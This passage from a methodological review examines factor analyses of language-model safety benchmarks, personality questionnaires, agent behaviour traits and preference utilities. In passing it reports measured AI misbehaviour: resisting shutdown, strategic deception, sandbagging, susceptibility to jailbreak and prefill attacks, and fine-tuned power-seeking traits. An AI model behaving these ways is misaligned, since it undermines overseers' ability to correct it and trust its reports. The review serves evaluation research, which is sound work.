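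Some of the structure seems to come from the models and questions themselves. In a separate analysis of 100 models, adding the map improved prediction of held-out answers in all ten data splits, even after accounting for tasks and correct answers. Another part of the structure depends on the scoring method. In a test of 18 models on four benchmarks, the grouping by correct answer was stronger when the evaluator compared the probabilities of labels such as "(B)" than when it compared those of the full answer texts, with the same prompt in both cases.

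Luo and colleagues found that removing the answer term made the ranking agree less with one based on answer texts, which came from prompts without labels. With one very weak model excluded, the rank correlation fell from 0.98 to 0.88. The agreement should have improved if the term captured only an artefact of label scoring.

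## Safety benchmarks explained by one factor or by several

Researchers apply the same methods to safety benchmarks, where the latent variable is a tendency to behave safely rather than a skill. Of three studies from 2026, two found a single factor and one found three. A developer can reasonably compare models on a single safety score if there is only one factor, but if there are several, the score depends on how much weight the test happens to give each.

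### One component across 37 behaviours

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as honesty, privacy protection and acceptance of shutdown. Many scenarios put the model under pressure over several turns. In one, a user wants help polishing the pitch for a business that loses $90 on every customer, and answers the model's objections by citing experience at a startup accelerator. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded each conversation from 1 to 5. In a sample of 50 conversations, its grades correlated at 0.84 with those of human raters.

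The first principal component of the 37 scores explained 60.2% of the variance and the second explained 7.8%. The first eigenvalue was 22.28, far above the parallel analysis threshold for chance of 5.34, and 95.3% of the correlations between behaviours were positive. Petrova and Burden conclude that alignment is a unified construct, comparable to general intelligence in people.

As with the general factor in capability scores, the first component is too large to be due to chance, but a modest second one could easily be missed. With only 24 models, it would have to explain more than a quarter of the remaining variance to be detected. Petrova and Burden warn that the structure may not be stable. They also cite a Cronbach's alpha of 0.978, a measure of internal consistency, but this adds little evidence for a single factor. For standardised scores, alpha depends only on the number of scores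 and their average correlation, here 0.54. Alpha would be the same if the behaviours formed two groups, with correlations of 0.9 within each group and 0.2 between them.

Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative loading, at −0.113. Petrova and Burden take this to mean that better-aligned models show less self-preserving behaviour. But their rubric gives a high self-preservation score to models that support a kill switch, so a negative loading would mean that models that behave better in general are slightly worse at accepting shutdown. With only 24 models, chance typically produces correlations of about 0.2 in either direction, so the loading is too small to support either interpretation.

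Petrova and Burden checked whether the factor merely reflects capability. Across the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many capability benchmarks, the factor's correlation with the index was 0.72. Capability would account for 52% of the variance in the factor. With so few models, the 95% interval for that share runs from about 16% to 78%, even assuming the models are independent. The remaining variance need not reflect a unified disposition, since, as Petrova and Burden acknowledge, developers may simply train against many kinds of bad behaviour at once.

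### A single dimension of refusal

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied a narrower behaviour in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, using MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in ten languages. They sent each request in each language ten times to 61 model configurations, and a judge model labelled every response safe or unsafe. In a factor analysis of these labels, the first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, well above the conventional cutoff of 3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through a shared mechanism.

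They also report a Kaiser-Meyer-Olkin measure of 0.942 out of 1. This measure is high when the variables share enough variance to make factor analysis worthwhile, but it does not indicate how many factors there are. Data with two strong factors could score just as high.

On a second dataset, XSafety, the eigenvalue ratio was only 3.31, which Zhang and colleagues call borderline. Noise may partly explain the low ratio, because XSafety used one attempt per prompt instead of ten. In a simulation with a single true dimension, the first component captured 24% of the variance with one attempt and 73% with ten. A low ratio from one attempt is therefore weak evidence of a second dimension.

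The MultiJail result is based on 61 configurations, but these are only 16 base models at different sampling settings. Two settings of the same model differed by 0.044 in estimated safety on average, compared with 0.465 for different models with similar failure rates. A refit with one setting per model preserved the safety ranking almost exactly, but the published comparison does not cover whether the number of dimensions changed. Of the 61 configurations, 16 are versions of Grok, some of which gave unsafe answers far more often than any other model. The difference between those versions and the other configurations could account for much of the first eigenvalue.

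Even if a single factor reliably explained safety scores across models, that would not show that a shared mechanism within each model produces them. Refusal rates for different kinds of harm would still correlate across models if each model had a separate mechanism for each kind and careful developers trained all of them.

### Three factors behind eight benchmarks

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted a two-parameter IRT model to each of eight benchmarks, which gave every language model one ability estimate per benchmark. They then ran a factor analysis on these estimates for the 134 language models with complete data, allowing the factors to correlate.

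| Benchmark | Behaviour that earns credit | Scoring | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
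| TruthfulQA | Giving truthful answers | Text-similarity measure | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling potentially harmful health requests | String matching | Contextual harm |

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues kept three factors, although no model's RMSEA was low enough to indicate a good fit. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two factors explained 69%, with a CFI of 0.88, and three explained 77%, with a CFI of 0.97.

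Parallel analysis retained three factors when it used common factors, as the factor analysis did, and two when it used principal components. The third factor adds only 8% of the variance, or about 0.64 of one benchmark's worth. This is a lot by the common-factor standard, because unrelated benchmarks share almost no variance. Principal components also include the variance specific to each benchmark, so even in unrelated data the third eigenvalue is slightly above 1, which a small factor can't easily exceed.

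In an appendix, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues skipped the first step and fitted models with one to four abilities directly to 5,055 items. They calibrated the items on some of the language models and predicted the answers of the others. A second ability improved the held-out log-likelihood by 14,718, a third by a further 6,794 and a fourth by a further 2,286. These gains are small per answer. The geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the language models' actual answers rose from 0.660 with one ability to 0.674 with two, 0.681 with three and 0.684 with four. The Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, was best with two abilities. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore treat at least two abilities as the robust conclusion and say that they cannot cleanly decide between two and three.

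### Why the counts differ

The studies measured different things. Neither of the first two tested whether models answer harmless requests that look dangerous, so a model that refuses too much could still score well. But adding such a test would not necessarily have produced a second factor. In the eight-benchmark data, OR-Bench-Hard correlates negatively with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench (−0.67 to −0.77) and loads on the same factor with the opposite sign. The item-level fit also captures this opposition with a single ability. Another dimension is needed mainly for the pair of TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer. Most of the behaviours that Petrova and Burden class as honesty load strongly on their single component, but these behaviours concern lying and flattery under pressure, whereas TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

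Small samples also make the number of factors unreliable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The ability to recognise harmless records of agent activity had a rank correlation of −0.64 with refraining from harmful tasks across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models. A quarter of random seven-model subsets produced a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value. Parallel analysis on the 18 models retained no factors, and Wang and colleagues make no claim about latent structure.

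The percentages of variance are not directly comparable either. If every pair of eight benchmarks correlated at 0.47, one common factor would explain 47% of the variance, but the first principal component would explain 54%. Some of the gap between Petrova and Burden's 60.2% and the 47% for eight benchmarks therefore comes from the difference in method.

Total scores can hide structure within a benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' two-step analysis assumes that each benchmark measures one ability. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, using 398 HarmBench items and 81 models. They measured error on held-out responses by log-loss, where lower is better. A two-parameter model with one dimension scored 0.470. Models with two to ten dimensions all scored between 0.282 and 0.287, so no number of dimensions in that range stood out.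 A model with separate dimensions for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text scored 0.258.

Part of that improvement may come from the shape of the response curve rather than the number of dimensions. When Stewart and colleagues kept a single dimension but gave each item a minimum probability of a safe response, log-loss fell from 0.470 to 0.322, about 70% of the full drop to 0.258. The remaining difference still favours several dimensions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 296 HarmBench items rather than 398, so the two analyses do not cover exactly the same items.

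A single dimension can also dominate without being sufficient. Zhang and colleagues' eigenvalue ratio measures how much larger the first dimension is than the second, whereas held-out prediction measures whether adding the second improves predictions. MultiJail could have a high eigenvalue ratio and still be predicted better with two dimensions.

### Factors that rest on two benchmarks

Truthfulness and contextual harm are each measured by only two benchmarks, but three are needed to determine a factor's loadings from its own benchmarks alone. The 0.52 correlation between TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer is consistent with both measuring the factor equally well, or with one measuring it almost perfectly and the other mostly measuring something else.

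A correlated factor can supply the missing information. AdvBench and Health-ORSC correlate at 0.58, and the contextual-harm factor correlates at 0.65 with refusal strictness. Suppose, for illustration, that HarmBench correlates at 0.50 with AdvBench and at 0.40 with Health-ORSC. If these correlations arise only because the two factors are related, the loadings of AdvBench and Health-ORSC must be in the ratio 0.50/0.40 = 1.25. The product of the loadings is the correlation between the two benchmarks, 0.58, so the loadings are 0.85 and 0.68. Refusal strictness can't be used in this way to find the truthfulness loadings, because those two factors correlate at only 0.01. The ratio would be between two correlations close to zero, each with a sampling error of about 0.09 for 134 models.

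This calculation assumes that neither benchmark loads directly on the other factor. Exploratory factor analyses like this one do not impose that assumption, and the assumption seems to be false for at least one benchmark. AHB and TruthfulQA correlate at −0.56, and they could not correlate that strongly if AHB measured only refusal strictness, TruthfulQA measured only truthfulness, and the two factors were almost unrelated.

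Two benchmarks can also correlate because of how researchers score them. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two that use string matching, which searches an answer for set phrases. A model that refuses in unusual words could lose points on both, however safe its answers are. The refusal-strictness factor likewise consists of the four benchmarks that language models scored. The factors may still reflect real differences in behaviour, but researchers cannot separate these from differences in scoring with only the eight scores. Rescoring all the answers with the same judge would help, as would adding a third benchmark, scored in another way, to each of the small factors. The factor names may also be misleading, since Do-Not-Answer tests refusal but helps to define the truthfulness factor. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that their factor names summarise loading patterns and that they have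 not validated them as constructs.

### Whether the best items stay the best

The abilities that go into such a factor analysis depend on estimates of each item's difficulty and discrimination. These estimates are unstable when there are many items and few models. If an item perfectly separates stronger from weaker models, the best-fitting curve is a vertical step, and the item's estimated discrimination grows without limit.

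Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested stability by randomly splitting the models into two halves and fitting each half separately. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and calculated how much of that discrimination remained in the other. Averaged over ten splits, the items kept only 28% of it on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Some loss is inevitable, because the highest estimates are partly due to chance. When the researchers added prior distributions that make extreme values less likely, the items kept 68% and 76%.

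The priors prevent runaway estimates, but retention alone does not prove that they make the estimates more accurate. A prior strong enough to force every item to the same discrimination would give 100% retention and no information about which items are best. The priors here are much weaker, since most of the estimates reportedly barely changed. The random halves also share developers and model families, so the test does not measure how well the estimates transfer to a new family.

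Prediction on held-out models is a better check. With 25 selected items, the error in estimating refusal strictness was 0.047, compared with 0.062 for random items. For truthfulness, the error was 0.041 compared with 0.048. For contextual harm, selected items were only slightly better, with an error of 0.065 compared with 0.067.

### What a release decision can rest on

A developer could not safely rely on an average of these eight benchmarks to decide whether to release a model, because five of them reward refusing harmful requests and only one specifically rewards answering harmless ones. If a new version refused more requests of both kinds, gaining 10 points on each of the five and losing 30 on the one that rewards answering, its average would still rise by 2.5 points. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score makes the refusal benchmarks statistically consistent, but it also counts refusing harmless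 requests as a safety gain. Factor analysis cannot settle how to weigh answering harmful requests against refusing harmless ones, because that is a value judgement.

A general factor cannot replace tests of specific behaviours. Petrova and Burden suggest that future evaluations could use a few well-chosen behaviours as proxies for the rest, but their first component explains much more of the variance in some behaviours than in others. It explains 93% for strategic deception, 24% for prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer, and 5% for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the highest overall score, 4.66 out of 5, but scored only 3.36 on prefill attacks. Correlations across finished models also do not show how further training would change any one of them, so they cannot confirm Petrova and Burden's suggestion that training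 on one behaviour may improve others.

Replacing one benchmark with another requires evidence for that particular pair, and a shared label is not enough. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench abilities correlate at 0.89, so one could stand in for the other in routine screening. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that model rankings agreed consistently across capability benchmarks with the same label, but not across safety benchmarks that shared one. Among the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, Llama-3.1-8B scored best on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but it correctly recognised only 4% of harmless activity records. A weak model can appear safe on AgentHarm because the score does not distinguish refusing a task from failing at it.

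The evidence better supports setting a separate minimum score for each behaviour that matters to the release, with harmful compliance and excessive refusal shown side by side. For a new version of an existing model, the developer can use the same prompts and judge to check whether any of those scores has fallen. This check covers only the kinds of requests in the test. None of the three factor studies compared its scores with harm after release.

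## Personality traits inferred from models' answers and actions

Psychologists derived the Big Five personality traits from half a century of factor analysis of trait words, according to *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026). The traits are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Questionnaires measure them by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "I worry about things". Language models can answer the same questionnaires, and researchers add up the answers to give each model a personality score. More recent studies infer traits from what models do instead.

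### Measurement invariance

Comparing the neuroticism of people and language models requires that each test item relate to the trait in the same way in both populations, which psychologists call measurement invariance. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, write it as F(x | w, v) = F(x | w), meaning that at a given trait level w, the answers x have the same distribution in every group v. Researchers usually check it in steps. Configural invariance means that the same items belong to the same factors in both groups. Metric invariance adds equal loadings, and scalar invariance adds equal average answers at the same trait level.

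A formula from Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, shows how invariance can fail. The answer to an item is

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise,

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait and b is a tendency to give high answers whatever the item says. The sign k is +1 for a forward item such as "I worry about things" and −1 for a reverse item such as "I keep my cool". Suppose that a person and a language model both have a neuroticism of 2 on a five-point scale, so m is 3. The person has no bias and answers 2 and 4. The model has b = 1 and answers 3 and 5. After the usual rescoring of the reverse item (6 minus the answer), the person scores 2 on both items, while the model scores 3 and 1. A questionnaire with only forward items would make the model look more neurotic than the person, and one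 with only reverse items would make it look less so.

### The first tests of the human structure

Sühr and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They measured agree bias as the average rescored answer to forward items minus the average for reverse items, which would be 3 − 1 = 2 for the model in the example. The average bias was close to zero among about a million people, 0.6 for GPT-4, and about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

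They then had each model answer the 60-item Big Five Inventory-2 in the role of 100 invented people. A confirmatory factor analysis with the five intended traits gave a CFI between 0.24 and 0.58, far below the conventional 0.95. Human answers to another questionnaire reached only 0.71, so a low CFI alone proves little. A more detailed structure, with three subscales per trait and an extra factor for the tendency to agree with statements regardless of content, is a more informative test because it fits human answers acceptably or nearly so. For the language models, the fitting procedure never converged on a solution. Cronbach's alpha did not reveal these problems. In one setting, Llama 2 had an average alpha of 0.94, higher than the human 0.87, although a single factor per trait fitted its answers badly.

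In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) compared questionnaires completed by 365 British adults with about 400 from each of three GPT models. On a questionnaire designed to measure six traits, the human data fitted the intended structure only moderately (CFI 0.75). For GPT-3.5, the fit produced impossible correlations above 1, and for GPT-4 it did not converge. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which ruled out factor analysis. When Peereboom and colleagues let the data determine the factors, the first factor for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 consisted almost entirely of reverse items. A response bias would produce that pattern, because it makes rescored answers to reverse items rise and fall together regardless of the items' content.

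Sühr and colleagues analysed roles played by one model at a time, and Peereboom and colleagues analysed repeated answers from one model at varying levels of randomness, so neither study sampled a population of models. If one person filled in a questionnaire 400 times, the differences between attempts would reflect mood and carelessness, and there would be no reason to expect the Big Five traits to appear in them. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population may be wrong.

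### Newer models, and the case for the questionnaires

Meyer and colleagues avoided this problem by treating each of 56 models as one respondent and comparing them with 20,993 people on a 300-item Big Five questionnaire. They correlated respondents' average answers to forward items with their average answers to reverse items, before any rescoring. If traits and biases are unrelated, the covariance of these averages is the variance of the bias b minus the variance of the trait θ, so the correlation is positive when bias varies more than the trait. Across the five traits, the correlations ran from −0.69 to −0.82 among people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among models.

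Bias therefore accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% among people. These percentages add no evidence beyond the correlation r between forward and reverse averages, because the share is (1 + r)/2 when the two averages vary equally. For example, r = 0.61 gives 81%, and r = −0.82 gives 9%. Among open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, the bias fell only slightly with size. The correlation was positive but weaker among the ten proprietary models, which are too few to support a firm conclusion about the most capable systems.

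In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models. They summarised each questionnaire by the main direction in which the models' answers differed, and one component explained 47.1% of the variance in these summaries. Models at one end more readily endorsed statements about feelings and bodily sensations, while models at the other end gave more socially desirable answers. This tendency depends on an item's content, unlike the yes-saying described in the other study, and neither tendency is one of the traits the questionnaires were meant to measure. This interpretation of the component is also partial. Human ratings of six item properties explained 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were related to the component, and those properties included social desirability and reference to feelings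 and bodily sensations.

*FATE-5* (2026) describes a framework by Serapio-García and colleagues for checking the reliability and validity of models' answers. Defenders of the questionnaires mostly use them to test whether a model can take on an assigned personality. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) argues that confirmatory fit and invariance are irrelevant for that purpose, since samples of people often fail the same tests. The CFI values of 0.71 and 0.75 for people support this objection, but the objection does not explain why forward and reverse items correlate with the opposite sign in models.

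Some newer models reproduce the human structure when they imitate particular people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared people's answers to the Big Five Inventory with those of models imitating them. Given only demographic information, Gemma-4-31B and gpt-oss-120b met configural invariance, the weakest kind of measurement invariance. DeepSeek V4-Flash met it after one reverse-scored item was removed. For Qwen 3.5 Plus, the items removed included four reverse-scored items for agreeableness. These results support using models to simulate human respondents, but they don't show that the models themselves differ along the Big Five, because the variation comes from the people being imitated.

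Writing new questionnaire items for language models doesn't guarantee that the models' answers will predict their behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) used such items and found a gap between what models reported and what they did.

### Traits from what agents do

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) inferred traits from records of agents at work in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*. They collected 345,667 records and, after filtering and sampling, analysed 27,803 that covered 80 models, 12 kinds of task and 50 harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled each step with actions such as planning, reasoning or executing. From these labels they computed 211 functional features, such as how often planning follows evaluation. They used a dictionary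 program to compute 107 linguistic features, such as the percentage of pronouns. They then used a regression to remove the average effect of each task and harness.

A feature had to pass three tests to count as a trait of the model:

- Stability. They split a model's runs on one kind of task in half and correlated the two averages across all pairs of model and task. Because each half contains fewer runs than the whole, they corrected the correlation r to 2r/(1 + r), which had to reach 0.7. An r of 0.54 is just enough.
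- Consistency. For each pair of tasks, they correlated the models' averages on one task with those on the other. The mean of these correlations had to reach 0.3, roughly the ceiling for human behaviour across situations.
- Discriminability. At least 10% of a feature's remaining variance had to lie between models and not between runs of the same model.

Of the 318 features, 179 passed the first test, 118 of those passed the second, and 79 passed all three. The last threshold is low, so a single run is weak evidence about the model for a feature that barely meets it. For such a feature, an average over 350 independent runs, about the number per model here, would still have a reliability of 0.97.

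Zhao and colleagues averaged each of the 79 features by model and analysed the 31 functional and 48 linguistic features separately, using principal axis factoring, parallel analysis and varimax rotation. They kept two functional factors and four linguistic ones. To check whether the factors depended on any one kind of task, they repeated the procedure with each of the 12 kinds left out in turn and compared the resulting factors.

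### Tucker's congruence

The comparison uses Tucker's congruence coefficient, the cosine between two columns of loadings a and b:

φ = Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² × Σbᵢ²).

Suppose a factor has loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 on three traits in one analysis, and 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 in another. The products of the paired loadings add up to 0.72 + 0.48 + 0.03 = 1.23. The squared loadings add up to 1.46 in the first analysis and 1.09 in the second, so φ = 1.23/√(1.46 × 1.09) = 0.98. This is above 0.95, the threshold for treating the two factors as the same. Values from 0.85 to 0.94 indicate similar factors.

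Unlike a correlation, φ does not subtract the average loading, so two factors can have a high φ just because their loadings are mostly positive. For example, loadings of (0.9, 0.7, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.7, 0.9) have a correlation of −1, but their φ is 1.39/1.55 = 0.90.

| Factor | Typical of a high-scoring model | Variance explained within its group | Mean φ with one task left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | Keeps stating what it will do next | 43% | 0.99 |
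| Deliberate | Analyses what it has observed before acting | 35% | 0.99 |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | 28% | 0.97 |
| Responsible | Uses words such as "we", "you" and "please" | 19% | 0.97 |
| Energetic | Narrates its own checking, with positive interjections | 17% | 0.93 |
| Absolutist | Uses many negations and words such as "always" | 7% | 0.91 |

The functional factors are very stable, but their φ values should be judged against a baseline above zero, because applying the formula to the published loadings of two different factors, planful and deliberate, gives a φ of 0.79. The absolutist factor is the least stable. Its φ fell to 0.61 without software engineering tasks, and it had no counterpart without dialogue tasks. All these comparisons vary the tasks and keep the same models, so they don't test whether a new set of models would produce the same factors.

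The functional factors are also strong partly because of how Zhao and colleagues defined the features. Twenty of the 31 involve planning or reasoning by definition. A model that plans often will tend to plan after evaluating, after reflecting and in the middle of a run, and each of these counts as a separate feature. The labels are only weakly validated. On 56 steps that a person also labelled, agreement beyond chance was 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning, where 1 is perfect agreement.

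None of the six factors correlated significantly with the models' Big Five answers after correction for multiple comparisons. The energetic factor and self-reported extraversion correlated at 0.07. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a gap between what models say about themselves and what they do. If the answers differ mostly because of response bias, as Meyer and colleagues found, they may contain little self-knowledge for behaviour to contradict.

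### Altered versions of one model

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, built a population of variants from each of three models. For each of 24 traits, such as narcissism or cooperation, they tried to raise the trait in up to four ways: an instruction in the system prompt, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 example answers, and reinforcement learning with a judge's score as the reward. They also lowered seven traits by fine-tuning. After excluding attempts that barely changed the targeted trait, they had 89 variants of Qwen3.5-9B, 75 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base and 73 of Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

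Each version then answered test questions for every trait, and GPT-5.6-luna graded the answers from 0 to 100. The factor analysis used a table with one row per version and one column for each of 19 traits, filled with changes from the unaltered model. Hunter and colleagues subtracted the average change for each method, so that a method's general side effects would not appear as a factor. They analysed each base model separately and kept three factors:

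- One factor combines narcissism (0.86), claims of superintelligence (0.85), risk-taking (0.83) and power-seeking (0.81).
- Another contrasts agreeableness (0.88) and care for the user (0.83) with punitiveness (−0.68).
- The remaining factor combines honesty and humility (0.92), cooperation (0.78) and rule-based ethics (0.75).

To check whether the factors recur, Hunter and colleagues compared each base model's loadings with the consensus of the other two, after pairing the factors that matched best. Every φ was at least 0.92. When they shuffled each trait's column independently, 95% of the values fell below 0.58, so the loadings are much more similar across base models than unrelated columns would produce. The number of factors is less certain. Parallel analysis suggested four for Nemotron, and only one or two when they used just the fine-tuned versions with raised traits. The analysis of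 those versions had at most 18 rows per model, too few to detect weak factors.

### Which population a factor describes

A factor summarises how the members of a particular population differ, so the same traits can form different factors in different populations, each correct for its own population. Suppose three models average (2, 2), (4, 4) and (6, 6) on cooperation and agreeableness. Across these models, the two traits rise together and form one factor. Now suppose every way of altering a model adds 1 to one trait and subtracts 1 from the other. Among the altered versions of any one model, the traits are perfectly negatively correlated, so they load on the factor with opposite signs.

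In the data from Hunter and colleagues, fine-tuning for cooperation lowered agreeableness by 0.52 standardised units and raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84, the opposite of what human psychology would suggest. Cases like this are why the general safety factor, which comes from finished models, is a poor guide to the effects of training.

Zhao and colleagues' factors describe another population, which spans several generations of models. Newer models scored much lower on the "responsible" factor, with a correlation of −0.68 between score and release date. A developer who fine-tunes one current model has no reason to expect its versions to differ on that factor.

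Factors computed from altered versions of a model are closer to what a developer needs, but their loadings still do not show the direction of an effect between traits. Fine-tuning for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, while fine-tuning for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. Loadings cannot represent this difference because they are based on correlations, which are the same in both directions.

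### Could shared prompts or a shared judge produce the agreement?

The three base models in Hunter and colleagues' study share target traits, example answers, test questions and a judge, and any of these could make the factors agree. Shuffling the columns doesn't rule this out, because it destroys every correlation between traits, including any that come from the judge or the examples. A φ above 0.58 therefore shows only that the correlations are real and similar across the models.

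The judge could plausibly be producing some of the correlations between traits. Each trait has its own questions, and the judge grades each answer for that trait alone, so a bad grade for spitefulness cannot directly lower the grade for agreeableness. But if a version becomes curt in all its answers, and curtness affects the judge's grades for both traits, those grades will be correlated in every base model. Hunter and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 regrade 1,200 answers, and its grades had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the original ones. This makes careless or erratic grading an unlikely explanation, but the two judges could still share a bias, and 1,200 answers spread over 237 versions and 24 traits are far too few to refit the factors.

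The evidence that the examples matter is stronger. In an earlier experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on neutral answers written by three other models. Its traits shifted towards those of the model that wrote the answers, with a correlation of 0.90 for Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for GPT-4.1-mini. The correlation for Nemotron was only 0.38, no better than chance. In the main study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of the examples for all three base models. Hunter and colleagues removed questions whose answers also expressed other traits, but they concede that they cannot cleanly separate the effects of the examples from properties of the models.

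The side effects of the different methods also suggest that shared materials contribute to the agreement. Between base models, the side effects of fine-tuning correlated at 0.69 on average. On the same base model, the side effects of fine-tuning correlated at 0.58 with those of system prompts and at 0.42 with those of reinforcement learning. Using the same method and examples on a different model thus gave a closer match than using a different method on the same model. But system prompts use no example answers, so the examples cannot explain all of the agreement between methods.

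Activations can be used to check the factors without relying on a judge. In another experiment, Hunter and colleagues used an earlier version of the data and a different set of six behavioural factors. They compared these factors with the directions in which fine-tuning moved the activations of Qwen3-8B-Base. Only empathy appeared in those directions more clearly than expected by chance. A more direct test would use a different writer of examples and a different judge for each base model, and then recompute φ.

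## Preferences explained by one utility scale or by a mixture of rankings

A researcher can also ask a language model which of two outcomes it would prefer, repeat the question for many pairs, and explain the answers by assigning each outcome a latent number, its utility. But the answers are often inconsistent. A model may choose A over B, B over C and C over A, which no single ranking can reproduce. Some researchers fit a single utility scale and treat such cycles as noise. Others explain them with several rankings, each consistent on its own.

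### From forced choices to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 language models pairs of these outcomes, and the models had to choose "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the two outcomes, because some models give the same letter in either order when the choice is close. Averaging over both orders turns that pattern into a 50% preference for each outcome. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the pattern as indifference, and averaging did make the utilities fit better.

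They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who published the idea in 1927. It is a random utility model, in which each option has a latent score and the choice goes to the option whose score plus noise is higher. Each outcome x has a mean utility μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). For every choice, the utilities of the two outcomes are independent draws from normal distributions with these parameters. The difference between the draws is also normal, so

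P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 2 and 1 and the standard deviations are 0.6 and 0.8, the square root is 1 and the probability is Φ(1) = 0.84.

Multiplying all four numbers by 10 and then adding 50 to both means gives means of 70 and 60 and standard deviations of 6 and 8. The probability is Φ(10/10), which is again 0.84. The choices therefore determine the direction of the utility scale, because the higher draw always wins, but not its origin or unit. As with ability in item response theory, only ratios of differences in utility are meaningful.

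A change of scale also preserves equalities between utilities, and the best-known results in *Utility Engineering* depend on these equalities. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utilities of different quantities N of a good, such as lives saved in a given country, and looked for quantities of two goods with equal utility. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. This exchange rate does not depend on the unit of utility, but it is sensitive to estimation error. If two curves both have a = 0.5 and their intercepts differ by 1.15, the exchange rate is e^(1.15/0.5), or about 10. An error of 0.35 in the difference between the intercepts would double or halve the rate.

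The evidence for a single utility scale is that it predicts held-out choices more accurately for larger language models. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also correlated strongly across seven languages and across different wordings and option labels. Preference cycles were rarer in larger models, and in the largest they appeared in fewer than 1% of sampled triples, compared with the 25% expected if the direction of every choice were random.

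Two language models with the same underlying ranking can produce cycles at different rates if one chooses more noisily. Suppose a small model chooses A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% and A over C 70%. One choice from each pair then forms a cycle with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.22. If a large model has the same ranking but probabilities of 95%, 95% and 99%, the probability of a cycle is about 0.01. The decline in cycles with model size is good evidence that larger language models choose more consistently, but it leaves open whether small ones lack a utility scale or follow one with more noise.

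### A stricter test of the single scale

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether noise around one ranking can explain the inconsistencies. Seven open-weight language models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, compared every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks. They chose the funnier of two jokes, which of two people to sacrifice to a runaway car, the larger of two American cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders, under four versions of the prompt and with random letters as labels.

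The test relies on strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. If the rates are 70% and 80%, A must beat C at least 80% of the time. The condition holds in any random utility model whose noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, because the probability of winning rises with the gap between two scores, and the gap between A and C is at least as large as the gap between A and B or between B and C.

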